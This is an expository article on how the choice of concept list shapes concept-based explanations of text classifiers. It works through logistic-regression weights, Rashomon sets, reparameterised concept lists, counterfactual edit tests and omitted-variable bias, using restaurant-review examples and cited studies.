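# How the Choice of Concept Vocabulary Determines the Explanation a Text Model Receives

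## How a list of concepts becomes an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" to a restaurant review, "toxic" to a comment, or "machine-written" to an essay. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, almost none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. Concept-based explanation is one way around this problem. Someone lists named properties that a text may have, such as "praises the food" or "complains about the service", and a simple formula over those properties either imitates the network or replaces it.

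Such a list is called a concept vocabulary, or concept list. A text's value on one concept is its concept score, and the formula multiplies that score by the concept weight. People mostly read the weights as the explanation. For example, they take a large positive weight on "praises the food" to mean "praise for the food pushes this classifier towards a positive label". Whether that claim is justified depends on where the weight came from.

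### One review, step by step

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its dataset of restaurant reviews with the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Its list has four concepts, and the review is positive on food and ambiance, negative on service, and unknown on noise, which it never mentions. The review's overall rating is four stars out of five.

Concepts are easier to use in a formula as yes/no questions. Does the review praise the food? Does it praise the ambiance? Does it complain about the service? Does it complain about noise? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the lobster review scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. A person, a language model or a trained detector can do the scoring. The wording of the questions loses some information, since a 0 on the noise question could mean either that the reviewer found the restaurant quiet or that the review doesn't mention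 noise.

The scores then go into a logistic regression, which Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, write in this form:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \phi_k(x)\right)$$

Here x is the text and Y is its label, with Y = 1 for a positive review, so the left-hand side is the probability that x is labeled positive. K is the number of concepts on the list, φₖ(x) is the score of x on concept k, and θₖ is that concept's weight. The intercept θ₀ is the value of the sum for a text that scores zero on every concept. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

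A fitting program sets the weights by searching for the values of θ that make the labels of many scored texts most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero, while *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses one that tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which removes some concepts from the explanation.

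Suppose the fit gives an intercept of −0.5 and weights of +2.0 for praise of the food, +1.0 for praise of the ambiance, −1.5 for a complaint about the service and −0.8 for a complaint about noise (these numbers are invented). The sum for the lobster review is −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% probability that the review is positive. Each product of weight and score is that concept's contribution to this prediction. Food added 2.0, ambiance added 1.0, and service subtracted 1.5. Noise contributed nothing, despite its weight of −0.8, because its score is 0.

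Removing the complaint about the waiter from the review raises the sum to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. In Abraham and colleagues' example, the rating for "Excellent lobster and decor." rises to five stars. The weights change the sum, which is the logarithm of the odds, and affect the probability only through it, so the same service complaint lowers the probability by 19 percentage points for the lobster review and by 26 for a review without any praise.

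### What a weight means

A weight θₖ is the difference in log-odds between two texts that differ by one unit on concept k and have the same scores on every other concept on the list. It is a conditional association, so changing the other concepts on the list changes the comparison, even if the wording, scores and texts for concept k stay the same.

A made-up dataset contains 200 restaurant reviews, half of which complain about noise. Good restaurants are full, and full restaurants are loud, so complaints about noise and praise for the food tend to occur together.

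| | Complains about noise | Does not complain about noise |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 60 of 80 positive | 18 of 20 positive |
| Does not praise the food | 2 of 20 positive | 20 of 80 positive |

With noise as the only concept, the regression compares all noisy reviews, 62 out of 100 of which are positive, with all quiet ones, where 38 out of 100 are. The weight on noise is +0.98. When "praises the food" is added to the list, the regression compares noisy with quiet reviews at equal praise for the food (75% against 90% positive in the upper row, 10% against 25% in the lower), and the weight on noise becomes −1.10. Both weights come from fits without a penalty, and both describe the dataset correctly. Reviews that complain about noise are more often positive overall, but less often positive once praise for the food is equal. Someone who sees only "noise: +0.98" will probably read it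 as the effect of noise on a review, but the regression did not isolate that effect.

In ordinary linear regression, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the exact form of this dependence. The weight on concept k is the slope from regressing what is left of the outcome on what is left of concept k's scores, after removing from each everything that the other listed scores predict linearly. Each concept added to the list can remove more from both. The same idea applies to logistic regression, but the exact identity does not hold.

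*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites Taddy's 2013 finding that talk of national parks in the US Congress predicts a speaker's party. Public land and party support are both unevenly spread across the states, which makes parks look partisan when the issue itself is not. Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with summaries of congressional bills, in which they made some topics mark one group of texts before 2011 and the other group afterwards, so that the two effects cancelled over the whole period. Of the methods they tried, only a regression that let a feature's weight differ between periods recovered the pattern.

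A regression holds constant only the concepts on the list. An unlisted concept can vary freely, and the weights of the listed concepts can include its influence.

### A new predictor, a fixed predictor or a dataset

The same regression over the same list of concepts can be a predictor itself, approximate an existing predictor, or summarise a collection of labelled texts without reference to any predictor.

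In a concept bottleneck model, the formula is the predictor. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and wrote it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concept scores and f maps only those scores to the prediction. Two groups had built such systems in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the design for images, using modern networks. On knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, their best bottleneck model had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the scale they used). On bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing and beak features, their best one misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for a standard network.

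Researchers soon applied concept bottlenecks to text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put a layer of concepts such as Food, Ambiance and Service between a language model and a linear output, and found that the bottleneck usually reduced accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used the training labels to correct the concept scores, and their corrected model reached 98.06% accuracy on a set of Yelp reviews, compared with 97.78% for an ordinary fine-tuned network.

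In a current system for text by Butler and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, proposes ten yes/no features and scores every text on them, and a logistic regression learns the weights. The program then feeds the errors and the least useful features back to the language model, which proposes replacements, for up to 15 rounds. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, one of the ten original features remained in the final list. Test accuracy was 82.7% with the first list and 81.3% with the last. The two lists produce different classifiers, and each set of weights correctly describes its own, so it would be odd to ask which list gives the right explanation of "the classifier".

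Even there, the weights explain only the step from scores to prediction. If the language model marks a text as a complaint about service when it contains none, that error enters the sum. When Koh and colleagues change a concept in their model, they change the predicted score, but they make no claim about the effect of changing the real thing. Swelling, for example, may help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

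A post-hoc concept explanation is built for an existing predictor and does not change it. Abraham and colleagues include one, called S-Learner, in their comparison. They fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate restaurant reviews, and then train a logistic regression to reproduce BERT's outputs from the four concept labels, even where a human reader would disagree with those outputs. A different list of concepts would produce a different regression but leave BERT unchanged. *MCCE* (2024) relies on this separation in experiments that remove one or two of the four concepts from the explainer while keeping the BERT, RoBERTa or Llama-3 classifier under study the same.

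The approach is still used for much larger models. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) prompts a language model with many simulated patient scenarios, fits a regression to the pairs of inputs and answers, and reads the coefficients as an account of the medical knowledge that the model encodes. But a surrogate can fit a model's outputs well and still predict poorly how they would change if the text changed. Abraham and colleagues tested explanation methods against real edits of reviews, and most did no better than a crude baseline that compared BERT's output on the original review with its output on an unrelated review that had the desired concept labels.

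Some work uses the same methods to explain a dataset. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) ask which features of a restaurant review go with a high or low rating. They find, for example, that "mentions plans to return to the restaurant" goes with high ratings and "mentions issues related to food safety" with low ones. They use regressions and neural networks as tools for explaining customers' ratings, and don't try to explain how those models work. Xu and colleagues' work on congressional speeches also explains a dataset.

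A dataset and a classifier trained on it may not be interchangeable, even if the classifier is good and has picked up the patterns in the data. Abraham and colleagues tested this by having crowdworkers rewrite reviews to change one concept and leave the rest as it was (a counterfactual edit). Other crowdworkers then rated the results. The table gives the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive, for the human ratings and for BERT.

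| Concept changed | Human rating | BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The two columns nearly agree for food and noise, but service changes BERT's predicted rating by almost half a star more than it changes people's ratings. Even a perfectly accurate description of how service affects people's ratings would therefore be wrong about this classifier, and a better concept list would not fix that.

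So two concept lists can give different explanations of the same predictor only when that predictor is a fixed black box. Both explanations can then be checked against what the predictor returns for each possible text. They are incompatible if they imply different answers to the same question about what the predictor would do if a text were changed. For example, one might imply that removing the rude waiter from the lobster review would raise BERT's rating, and the other that it would not. Running BERT on the edited review shows which is right. Two bottleneck models that differ on the waiter are two models that behave differently, although a bottleneck model also counts as a fixed predictor if it is frozen and then explained with a different list. Two regressions on a dataset may disagree about the sign of a weight and both be right, as with the noise complaints, because they hold different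 variables constant.

The work of Dugan and colleagues shows how easily an explanation of one system can be mistaken for an explanation of another. They extract named features from the internal activity of a neural network that detects AI-written text, then fit a logistic regression on those features. Because the regression is trained on the true labels, human or AI, and not on the detector's outputs, the result is a new detector made from parts of the old one, and they present it that way. The regression's weights explain the new detector but are at best suggestive evidence about the original. On one of their test sets, with both systems set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the original network detects 77.9% of the AI-written texts and the version restricted to well-described features detects 67.9%.

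### Where the list comes from

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) places concept-based models on a spectrum from full human supervision to none. For text, concept lists mostly come from people, language models, or the internal activity of a network.

Lists from people tend to be short because annotation is expensive. Abraham and colleagues used four restaurant concepts, and each label needed five crowdworkers, over some 15,000 texts. Language models removed that limit. Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT four human concepts for film reviews (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) and asked what else matters in judging a film; "soundtrack" was one of the additions. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts class by class and ended up with 208 to 476 per dataset. Scoring every text in the largest dataset on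 every concept with a language model would have taken more than 266 million queries, so they instead calculated how similar each text was to each concept name. The resulting score is a number rather than a yes/no answer, and it may carry information about the class label beyond the named concept.

Learned features reverse the order of work, since the variable is found first and named later. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a long row of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, describes the usual sequence, which is to record the model's activity, learn a set of concept dimensions from it, give each dimension a human-readable label, and estimate how much each contributes to the predictions. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text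 Classification* (2025) applies such methods to classifiers from BERT up to the much larger Mistral, with 20 concepts per method.

A feature found in this way may describe the network's activity accurately and still have no part in its decision. To address this, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, place their learned dimensions on the path to the prediction. They then measure how much more the output changes when they switch off the most influential dimensions than when they switch off random ones. A language model helps name the dimensions after training. Because the names have no role in the computation, changing them would not change the classifier. This differs from the features that Butler and colleagues use, where the wording of the question determines the score.

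None of these sources yields an obviously complete list. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by predicting hospital readmissions from doctors' notes. Even a simple concept like smoking status can be replaced by "has quit smoking" or the broader "substance use", and each of those can be refined further. Their program searches through such alternatives and typically keeps no more than 20 concepts.

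## When two concept lists predict equally well

Anyone explaining a classifier could use a different concept list, and accuracy often doesn't help them choose. On AG News, Butler and colleagues replaced nine of their ten features and the accuracy barely changed. A regression on word frequencies, whose vocabulary consists of single words, was nearly as accurate, at 80.0%. A reader of all three sets of weights would get three accounts of what makes a news item a business story. Whether those accounts contradict each other depends on why the accuracies are so similar.

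### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models perform about equally well on the same task (*Rashomon in the Streets*, 2025). The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give coherent but inconsistent accounts of one event.

The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. It contains every model of a given kind whose error is at most a small tolerance above that of a reference model:

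$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} \;:\; L(h) \le L(h_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here 𝓗 is the set of models being considered, for example all logistic regressions over a given concept list. L(h) is the error of model h, usually measured on texts not used to train it. h_ref is the reference model, and ε is the tolerance.

Definitions of "equally well" vary, and the choice affects which models qualify. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a tolerance relative to the best observed error. If that error is 0.20, a relative tolerance of 3% admits models with errors up to 0.206, while an absolute tolerance of 0.03 admits errors up to 0.23. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, compare models in pairs and allow several measures of performance, each with its own tolerance. They say two models show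 "multiplicity" if the models are similar on all of those measures but differ by more than some threshold on another, such as how often their predictions conflict or how fairly they treat two groups.

To compare two concept lists, we can let 𝓗 contain all the formulas over either list. The definition also works for post-hoc explanations if L measures the distance from an existing predictor's outputs rather than from the true labels. The members of the set are then competing explanations of the same black box. Their outputs are all close to its outputs on the tested texts, but we don't know how close they would be on other texts.

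### Three reasons for a tie

Sometimes two lists predict equally well because they are translations of each other, meaning that the scores on either list determine the scores on the other for every possible text. Sometimes they name different properties that happen to occur together in the available texts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a bird species that a model can identify equally well by its wing pattern or beak shape. Sometimes the two predictors make about the same number of errors, but on different texts.

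Differing errors are easy to detect by comparing the predictions text by text, but one can learn very little about them from accuracy alone. Two classifiers that are each right on 820 of the same 1,000 texts might agree on every text, or they might disagree on as many as 360 if they never misclassify the same text.

The AG News result leaves this open too. Butler and colleagues used 500 news items and tested on 100 of them in each of three different splits. The two lists averaged 82.7% and 81.3% accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2.6 points. The difference of 1.4 points is only one or two test items, too small for this test to separate the lists, but their predictions could still differ on up to 36 items in an average split.

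Merging the lists is another useful way to check whether they are translations of each other. If they are, the best formula over both fits no better than the best formula over one. A clear improvement on new texts means that at least one list contains information the other lacks. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, describe social media posts with a list of adjectives that social scientists compiled, and use the adjectives to recognise hate speech and replies that counter it. When they combined the adjective scores with a neural network's numerical representation of each post, performance rose by 1.8% on average over five datasets. They conclude that the adjectives capture complementary information, which a translation of the network's representation would not.

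If merging the two lists doesn't improve prediction and their predictions match, the lists may be translations of each other or merely correlated. Only texts that break the correlation can distinguish these cases, so more text of the same sort won't help.

### The same predictor in other coordinates

Suppose a predictor's output is exactly 2 × food + 0 × service, where food is 1 if a review praises the food and 0 otherwise, and service is defined the same way. The output could be the log-odds of a positive label, with an intercept of zero. With the list {food, service}, the weights are 2 and 0, so a reader would naturally conclude that the predictor ignores service.

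The same predictor can also be written with a different list, {food + service, food − service}. The first concept is the number of things the review praises, from 0 to 2. The second is 1 if the review praises only the food, −1 if it praises only the service, and 0 otherwise, so it could be called "prefers the food to the service". The two scores add up to 2 × food, so the predictor now has weights of 1 and 1. It therefore appears to reward praise of any kind and give a bonus when the food is the better part, with service seeming to matter to both.

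But if a review is changed only by adding praise for the service, the number of things praised goes up by 1 and the preference for the food goes down by 1. Both have a weight of 1, so the changes cancel. Both explanations therefore imply that changing service alone doesn't affect the output, and they agree about every other change too. They seem to conflict only because their weights describe different changes. The weight of 1 on "prefers the food" describes how the output changes when that score rises while the amount of praise stays the same. For example, moving from a review that praises only the service to one that praises only the food raises the score by 2, and the output also rises by 2.

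The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write c_A(x) for the column of scores of text x on list A, and suppose the scores on list B are c_B(x) = M c_A(x), where M is an invertible matrix of fixed numbers. The predictor's output is

$$\theta_A^{\top} c_A(x) = \theta_A^{\top} M^{-1} c_B(x) = \left(M^{-\top}\theta_A\right)^{\top} c_B(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_B = M^{-\top}\theta_A$$

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. In the example,

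$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A concept's weight can change in this way even if the concept stays on the list with the same wording. With the list {service, food + service}, the same predictor has a weight of −2 on service and +2 on the total. The −2 applies when a review gains praise for the service while the total stays fixed, which requires the review to lose its praise for the food. A reader might mistake the −2 for a penalty on praise for the service.

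Even rewording a concept as its negation can change the explanation. In the invented formula for the lobster review, "complains about noise" had a weight of −0.8 and contributed nothing, because the review doesn't mention noise. If we replace it with "does not complain about noise", the weight becomes +0.8, the intercept falls from −0.5 to −1.3, and every review's prediction stays the same. But the lobster review now scores 1 on the new concept, so noise contributes 0.8 to its result. A bar chart of contributions would show a bar for noise only with the second wording.

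Exact translations are rarer in practice than this algebra suggests. If a language model scores each concept separately, its score for "how many of the two does the review praise?" won't always equal the sum of its scores for the two separate questions. Penalties on large weights also break the equivalence. Butler and colleagues penalize squared weights, so the penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 for the predictor in terms of {food, service}, and 2² + 2² = 8 for the same predictor in terms of {service, food + service}. With the same penalty strength, the fitting program would generally return somewhat different predictors for the two lists, even though both lists can express the same predictors. Sparsity also depends on the list, since the predictor needs one non-zero weight if "food" is on the list but two with {food + service, food − service}.

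### A test for incompatible explanations

So different weights are not enough to make two explanations incompatible, and neither are opposite signs. The explanations have to disagree about the effect of some edit to a text, which every list can be used to predict. If someone changes text x into text x′, the explanation over list A implies that the output will change by

$$\Delta_A = \theta_A^{\top}\left(c_A(x') - c_A(x)\right)$$

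and the explanation over list B implies a change Δ_B, calculated the same way from its own scores and weights. If Δ_A and Δ_B differ for some edit by more than the approximation error one is willing to accept, the explanations are incompatible, and running the predictor on x′ shows which of them is wrong, or whether both are. If the lists are translations and the weights follow the rule above, Δ_A and Δ_B are equal for every edit.

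Suppose praise for food and praise for service are perfectly correlated in a collection of reviews, so that every review praises both or neither. One predictor returns 2 × food and another returns 2 × service. Their outputs are identical on every review in the collection, so no measure of accuracy on those reviews can distinguish them. The table shows how the output changes after each edit to a review that praises both.

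| Edit | 2 × food | Same predictor, in terms of {food + service, food − service} | 2 × service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove praise for both | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Remove praise for the service only | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Remove praise for the food only | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The collection contains only the contrast in the top row, where all three columns agree. In the other two rows, the columns for the translated list still match, but the service predictor's output differs. If the two formulas are post-hoc explanations of a single black box, at most one of them can be right about the edited review, however well both fit the original collection.

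Real correlations are seldom perfect. If 5 reviews in 100 praise only one of the two things, those five contain all the evidence that distinguishes the predictors, and a difference in accuracy based on five reviews can easily be too small to distinguish from noise. Putting both concepts on one list doesn't add evidence. When the two scores are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so if the best sum is 2, weights of 5 and −3 fit as well as 1 and 1.

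A difference in weights is a stronger sign that two formulas disagree when they use the same concept list than when they use different lists. If the list and the scores stay the same, and each concept can vary independently of the others, two linear formulas with different weights must give different outputs for some text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly identical accuracy can assign attributions of opposite sign to the same feature, and that no diagnostic predicts when this will happen.

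### Ten models, one list

The most systematic search for equally accurate concept models uses images, and varies the model while keeping the concept list fixed. Feng, Zhang and colleagues wanted to find what they call a Rashomon slice, a small group of models that are all in the Rashomon set but differ as much as possible in how they use concepts. They trained ten concept bottleneck models at once for each of five image datasets. The ten shared a large frozen network, but each had its own small trainable additions, and the training objective penalised similar concept scores across the models.

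A model's total loss was the share of images it labelled wrongly plus the share of concepts it scored wrongly. A model qualified if its loss was within 0.03 of the lowest loss the team reached by ordinary training from random starting points, a margin of about 1.5 percentage points each for labels and concepts. The team found the ten most important concepts for each qualifying model, then counted the distinct concepts across all these lists. If every model relied most on the same ten concepts, the count would be 10.

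| Dataset | Rashomon slice | Ordinary training from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 59 | 43 |
| CUB (birds) | 63 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 61 | 36 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57 | 36 |
| CelebA (faces) | 6 | 6 |

The count for faces is 6 because that list has only six concepts. On AwA2, one model recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied on gnawing teeth and small size.

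The 59 is evidence of what is possible, since the training rewarded the models for being different. The 43 is probably more relevant for anyone training a single model in the usual way. It came only from different random starting points, and it is still far more than 10. The comparison between the columns is a little rough, because a method that produces fewer qualifying models will tend to have a smaller total.

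These models also make different predictions. On the face images, Feng, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often a model recognised a true positive in one group of people than in another. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 across ten models of comparable accuracy, so the models must make some of their errors on different faces. Much of the variety in the slice therefore comes from models that behave differently, rather than from ten descriptions of the same model.

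Explanations can disagree even when the model and the concept list stay the same. The importance scores in the slice study come from SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of including each one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it twice on the same trained model and the same rejected loan application. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. SHAP usually fills in "absent" inputs from a random sample of other cases, so a new sample can change the ranking. On their smaller tabular datasets, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on the larger ones it caused less. A linear formula over concepts can avoid this noise because each concept's contribution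 can be calculated directly from its weight and score.

The slice study is indirect evidence about concept lists. If ten models can rely on different parts of one long list and be equally accurate, then ten short lists drawn from those parts might well match each other in accuracy too. But nobody in that study built the short lists, and a shorter list could predict less accurately than the full one.

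Experiments that change the concept list for image and video models mostly report accuracy. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a general predefined list with lists that a language model wrote for the task, on the same four image networks. The predefined list was more accurate on all four, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points (82.60% against 80.34% for one network). For video, *Concepts in Motion* (2025) describes asking GPT-5 five times for a new list of more than 100 concepts. Accuracy varied only moderately between the five lists, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. The predictions are robust in that sense, but the explanations might not be, and stable accuracy would not alert a user to the difference.

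### Human and machine lists for text

Few text experiments change only the concept list. One by Tan and colleagues appears at first to do so. They trained models with four human concepts, then with a longer list that added concepts from ChatGPT. The longer list had ten concepts for restaurant reviews and eight for film reviews. The additions for restaurants included price, location, menu variety and waiting time. The table gives BERT's accuracy with and without a concept layer, on a five-way star rating for restaurants and a positive/negative label for films.

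| | Original data, human concepts | Enlarged data, human and ChatGPT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, with concept layer | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Restaurants, without concept layer | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Films, with concept layer | 77.4% | 97.6% |
| Films, without concept layer | 80.5% | 98.9% |

The film score rose by 20 points with the longer list, but BERT without any concepts also improved by 18 points. The growth in training data from 100 film reviews to 1,100 probably explains most of the gain. ChatGPT labelled the concepts in the added reviews, and when Tan and colleagues checked it against human labels for the four original restaurant concepts, it was right 69% to 79% of the time. A training method designed to cope with labelling errors raised the restaurant figure to 70.6%. Because the list, the texts and the reliability of the concept labels all changed together, the table does not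 isolate the effect of the list. The paper's only comment on the weights is that food and ambiance seem to count for more than noise and menu variety.

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) have GPT-4 generate the whole concept list. Their system shows GPT-4 a batch of texts that the current formula gets wrong and asks for a concept that would tell them apart. It keeps the concept if the formula improves, and repeats this for 30 rounds. GPT-4 also scores the texts on these concepts, usually as +1, −1 or 0, and a linear model learns the weights. On three sentiment classification datasets, the formula averaged 89.6% accuracy, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, such as sorting patents or spotting fake news, it averaged 74.5%, against 82.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On the restaurant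 reviews of Abraham and colleagues, its mean squared error in predicting stars was 0.367, compared with 0.567 for BERT and 0.300 for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

That comparison included no human-written list, but the system ran five times on the restaurant reviews with identical settings, producing five machine-written lists. Food quality, service quality, ambiance quality, menu variety and reviewer expectations appeared in most runs and tended to have large weights. The first three correspond to concepts on the human list of four. This is some evidence that independently generated lists can converge on the same main concepts, at least for restaurant reviews, where most people would name them too.

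However, the five lists did not predict equally well. Their errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48, and the two best lists contained concepts such as "Overall Restaurant Quality", which come close to restating the star rating. The second and fifth runs tied, so they are the natural pair for the edit test. Ludan and colleagues judged how similar their lists were by the correlations between concepts and the sizes of the weights, but large weights on the same concepts don't guarantee the same response to an edited review.

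The experiment by Butler and colleagues is closer to a test of the list alone, because the scoring and fitting methods stayed the same throughout. On the other two datasets, the program also discarded most of the original features. It kept three of ten for a set of online comments with seven emotion labels, and two of ten for credit reports written out as text. For the emotions, it replaced "presence of exclamation marks" with a feature about concrete threats and aggressive framing. But the new lists predicted better on both datasets, with average accuracy rising from 34.7% to 41.0% for the emotions and from 65.3% to 69.0% for the credit reports. Only on the news items did two almost entirely different lists predict about equally well.

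Lists of different lengths can also predict equally well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method in which language models compare pairs of items, such as cover letters, and a statistical model extracts common features from the reasons the language models give. The resulting lists match the accuracy of established methods with fewer and less repetitive features.

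Together, these studies make it plausible that quite different concept lists often predict equally well for text. They provide much less evidence about how often tied lists lead to incompatible explanations. Measuring that would require explaining one frozen classifier with several lists that fit it equally well and comparing the resulting explanations on edited texts, because the accuracies above don't show whether the explanations agree.

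### Offering several explanations, or fixing one list

If many lists work, a program could show the user several of them. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) designed a method for this in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on artificial points and hospital measurements, not on text. The method draws many complete concept models at random, with more probable models drawn more often (a Bayesian technique), and discards those below a minimum accuracy. Many of the remaining models are nearly identical, so the method starts with one and repeatedly adds the candidate furthest from those already chosen, until it has a small set, such as 20, for an expert to review. The expert can also keep a single concept and ask for others that would work well with it.

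The artificial dataset consists of six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon. A straight line can divide the clusters in 15 ways, each of which counts as a possible concept, and exactly seven combinations of concepts classify all the points correctly. With 20 proposals, the best versions of the method found six of the seven. The method found only one when the measure of difference was badly chosen, or when the program sorted the candidates into groups of similar ones and took one from each. On the hospital data, the label indicated whether at least two of five vital signs had crossed a danger threshold. The method recovered four of the five thresholds without having seen them, but missed the one for blood pressure.

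The seven solutions to the hexagon all classify the six observed clusters correctly, but their dividing lines run through different places. The choice of solution can therefore change how a new point that falls between clusters is classified.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead fixes the concept list before training. Different training runs still produce different parameters, but they all use the same concepts, the same method of computing each concept's contribution, and the same meaning of "absent". This makes explanations from different runs comparable, and a difference in a concept's weight can't be caused by a difference in the lists. Fixing the list doesn't show that it is a good one, and two runs may still weight its concepts differently.

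Brown and colleagues want the expert to choose the explanation that best matches the expert's own expectations. This is a reasonable way to choose among equally accurate models when the explanation is itself the predictor, as in a concept bottleneck model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues see a risk of cherry-picking even in this case, and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or publishing the whole set of models alongside the chosen one. For a post-hoc explanation of a classifier already in use, the expert's preference is not evidence of how the classifier works. Only the classifier's response to changed texts can show which concept list describes it, even if a doctor finds one list far more sensible than another.

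## What happens when a relevant concept is missing

If two properties of a text usually occur together, a concept list with only one of them may predict the model's output about as well as a list with both. But the omission can distort the weights far more than it reduces accuracy. Suppose a classifier responds to the quality of the food, but food is not on the list. The regression then attributes part of food's effect to any listed concepts correlated with food, so their weights may be too large or too small, or have the wrong sign. Food is then a missing confounder, an unlisted concept that affects the output and is correlated with a listed one.

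### The size of the error

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and for linear regression it has an exact formula. Let the predictor's output be f = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are concept scores and β₁ and β₂ are their true effects. An analyst lists only c₁. Least squares, which picks the weight with the smallest total squared error, divides the covariance of f and c₁ by the variance of c₁:

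$$\theta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, c_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(c_1)} = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_2, c_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(c_1)}$$

Here δ is the slope from regressing the missing concept, c₂, on the listed one, c₁. It measures how much c₂ tends to rise when c₁ rises by one unit. The listed concept's weight is its own effect plus δ times the missing concept's effect. This weight is correct only if the missing concept has no effect or δ is zero.

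An invented predictor, f = 2 food + 0.5 noise, gives a higher output for good food and, more weakly, for a loud and lively room. In the available reviews, louder places tend to have worse food, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.5. If both scores are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope from regressing food on noise is also −0.5. When food is missing from the concept list, the weight on noise is therefore 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. This weight implies that making a review one unit noisier, with the food unchanged, lowers the output by 0.5, but the predictor's output would rise by 0.5.

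Leaving out noise does much less harm. The weight on food becomes 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.75, a little below its true value of 2. The food-only regression explains 94% of the variance in the predictor's output, while the noise-only one explains 8%. An analyst who left out food could therefore have detected the omission from the poor fit.

A regression can fit well and still get weights wrong, especially small ones. Suppose f = 3 service + 0.1 noise + 0.3 decor, where decor and noise have a correlation of −0.5 and service is uncorrelated with both. Without decor, the regression still explains more than 99% of the variance in f, but the weight on noise changes from +0.1 to −0.05. An error of 0.15 would hardly matter for the weight on service, but it is enough to reverse the sign of the weight on noise.

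With several concepts on the list, δ is the slope of the missing concept on the listed one when the other listed concepts are held constant. Adding a relevant concept can therefore make the weight on another concept less accurate. Let f = noise + food + service, with a correlation of −0.5 between noise and food, +0.5 between noise and service, and none between food and service. If noise is the only listed concept, its weight is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct because the two errors cancel. Adding food removes only the negative error, and the weight on noise rises to 1.67.

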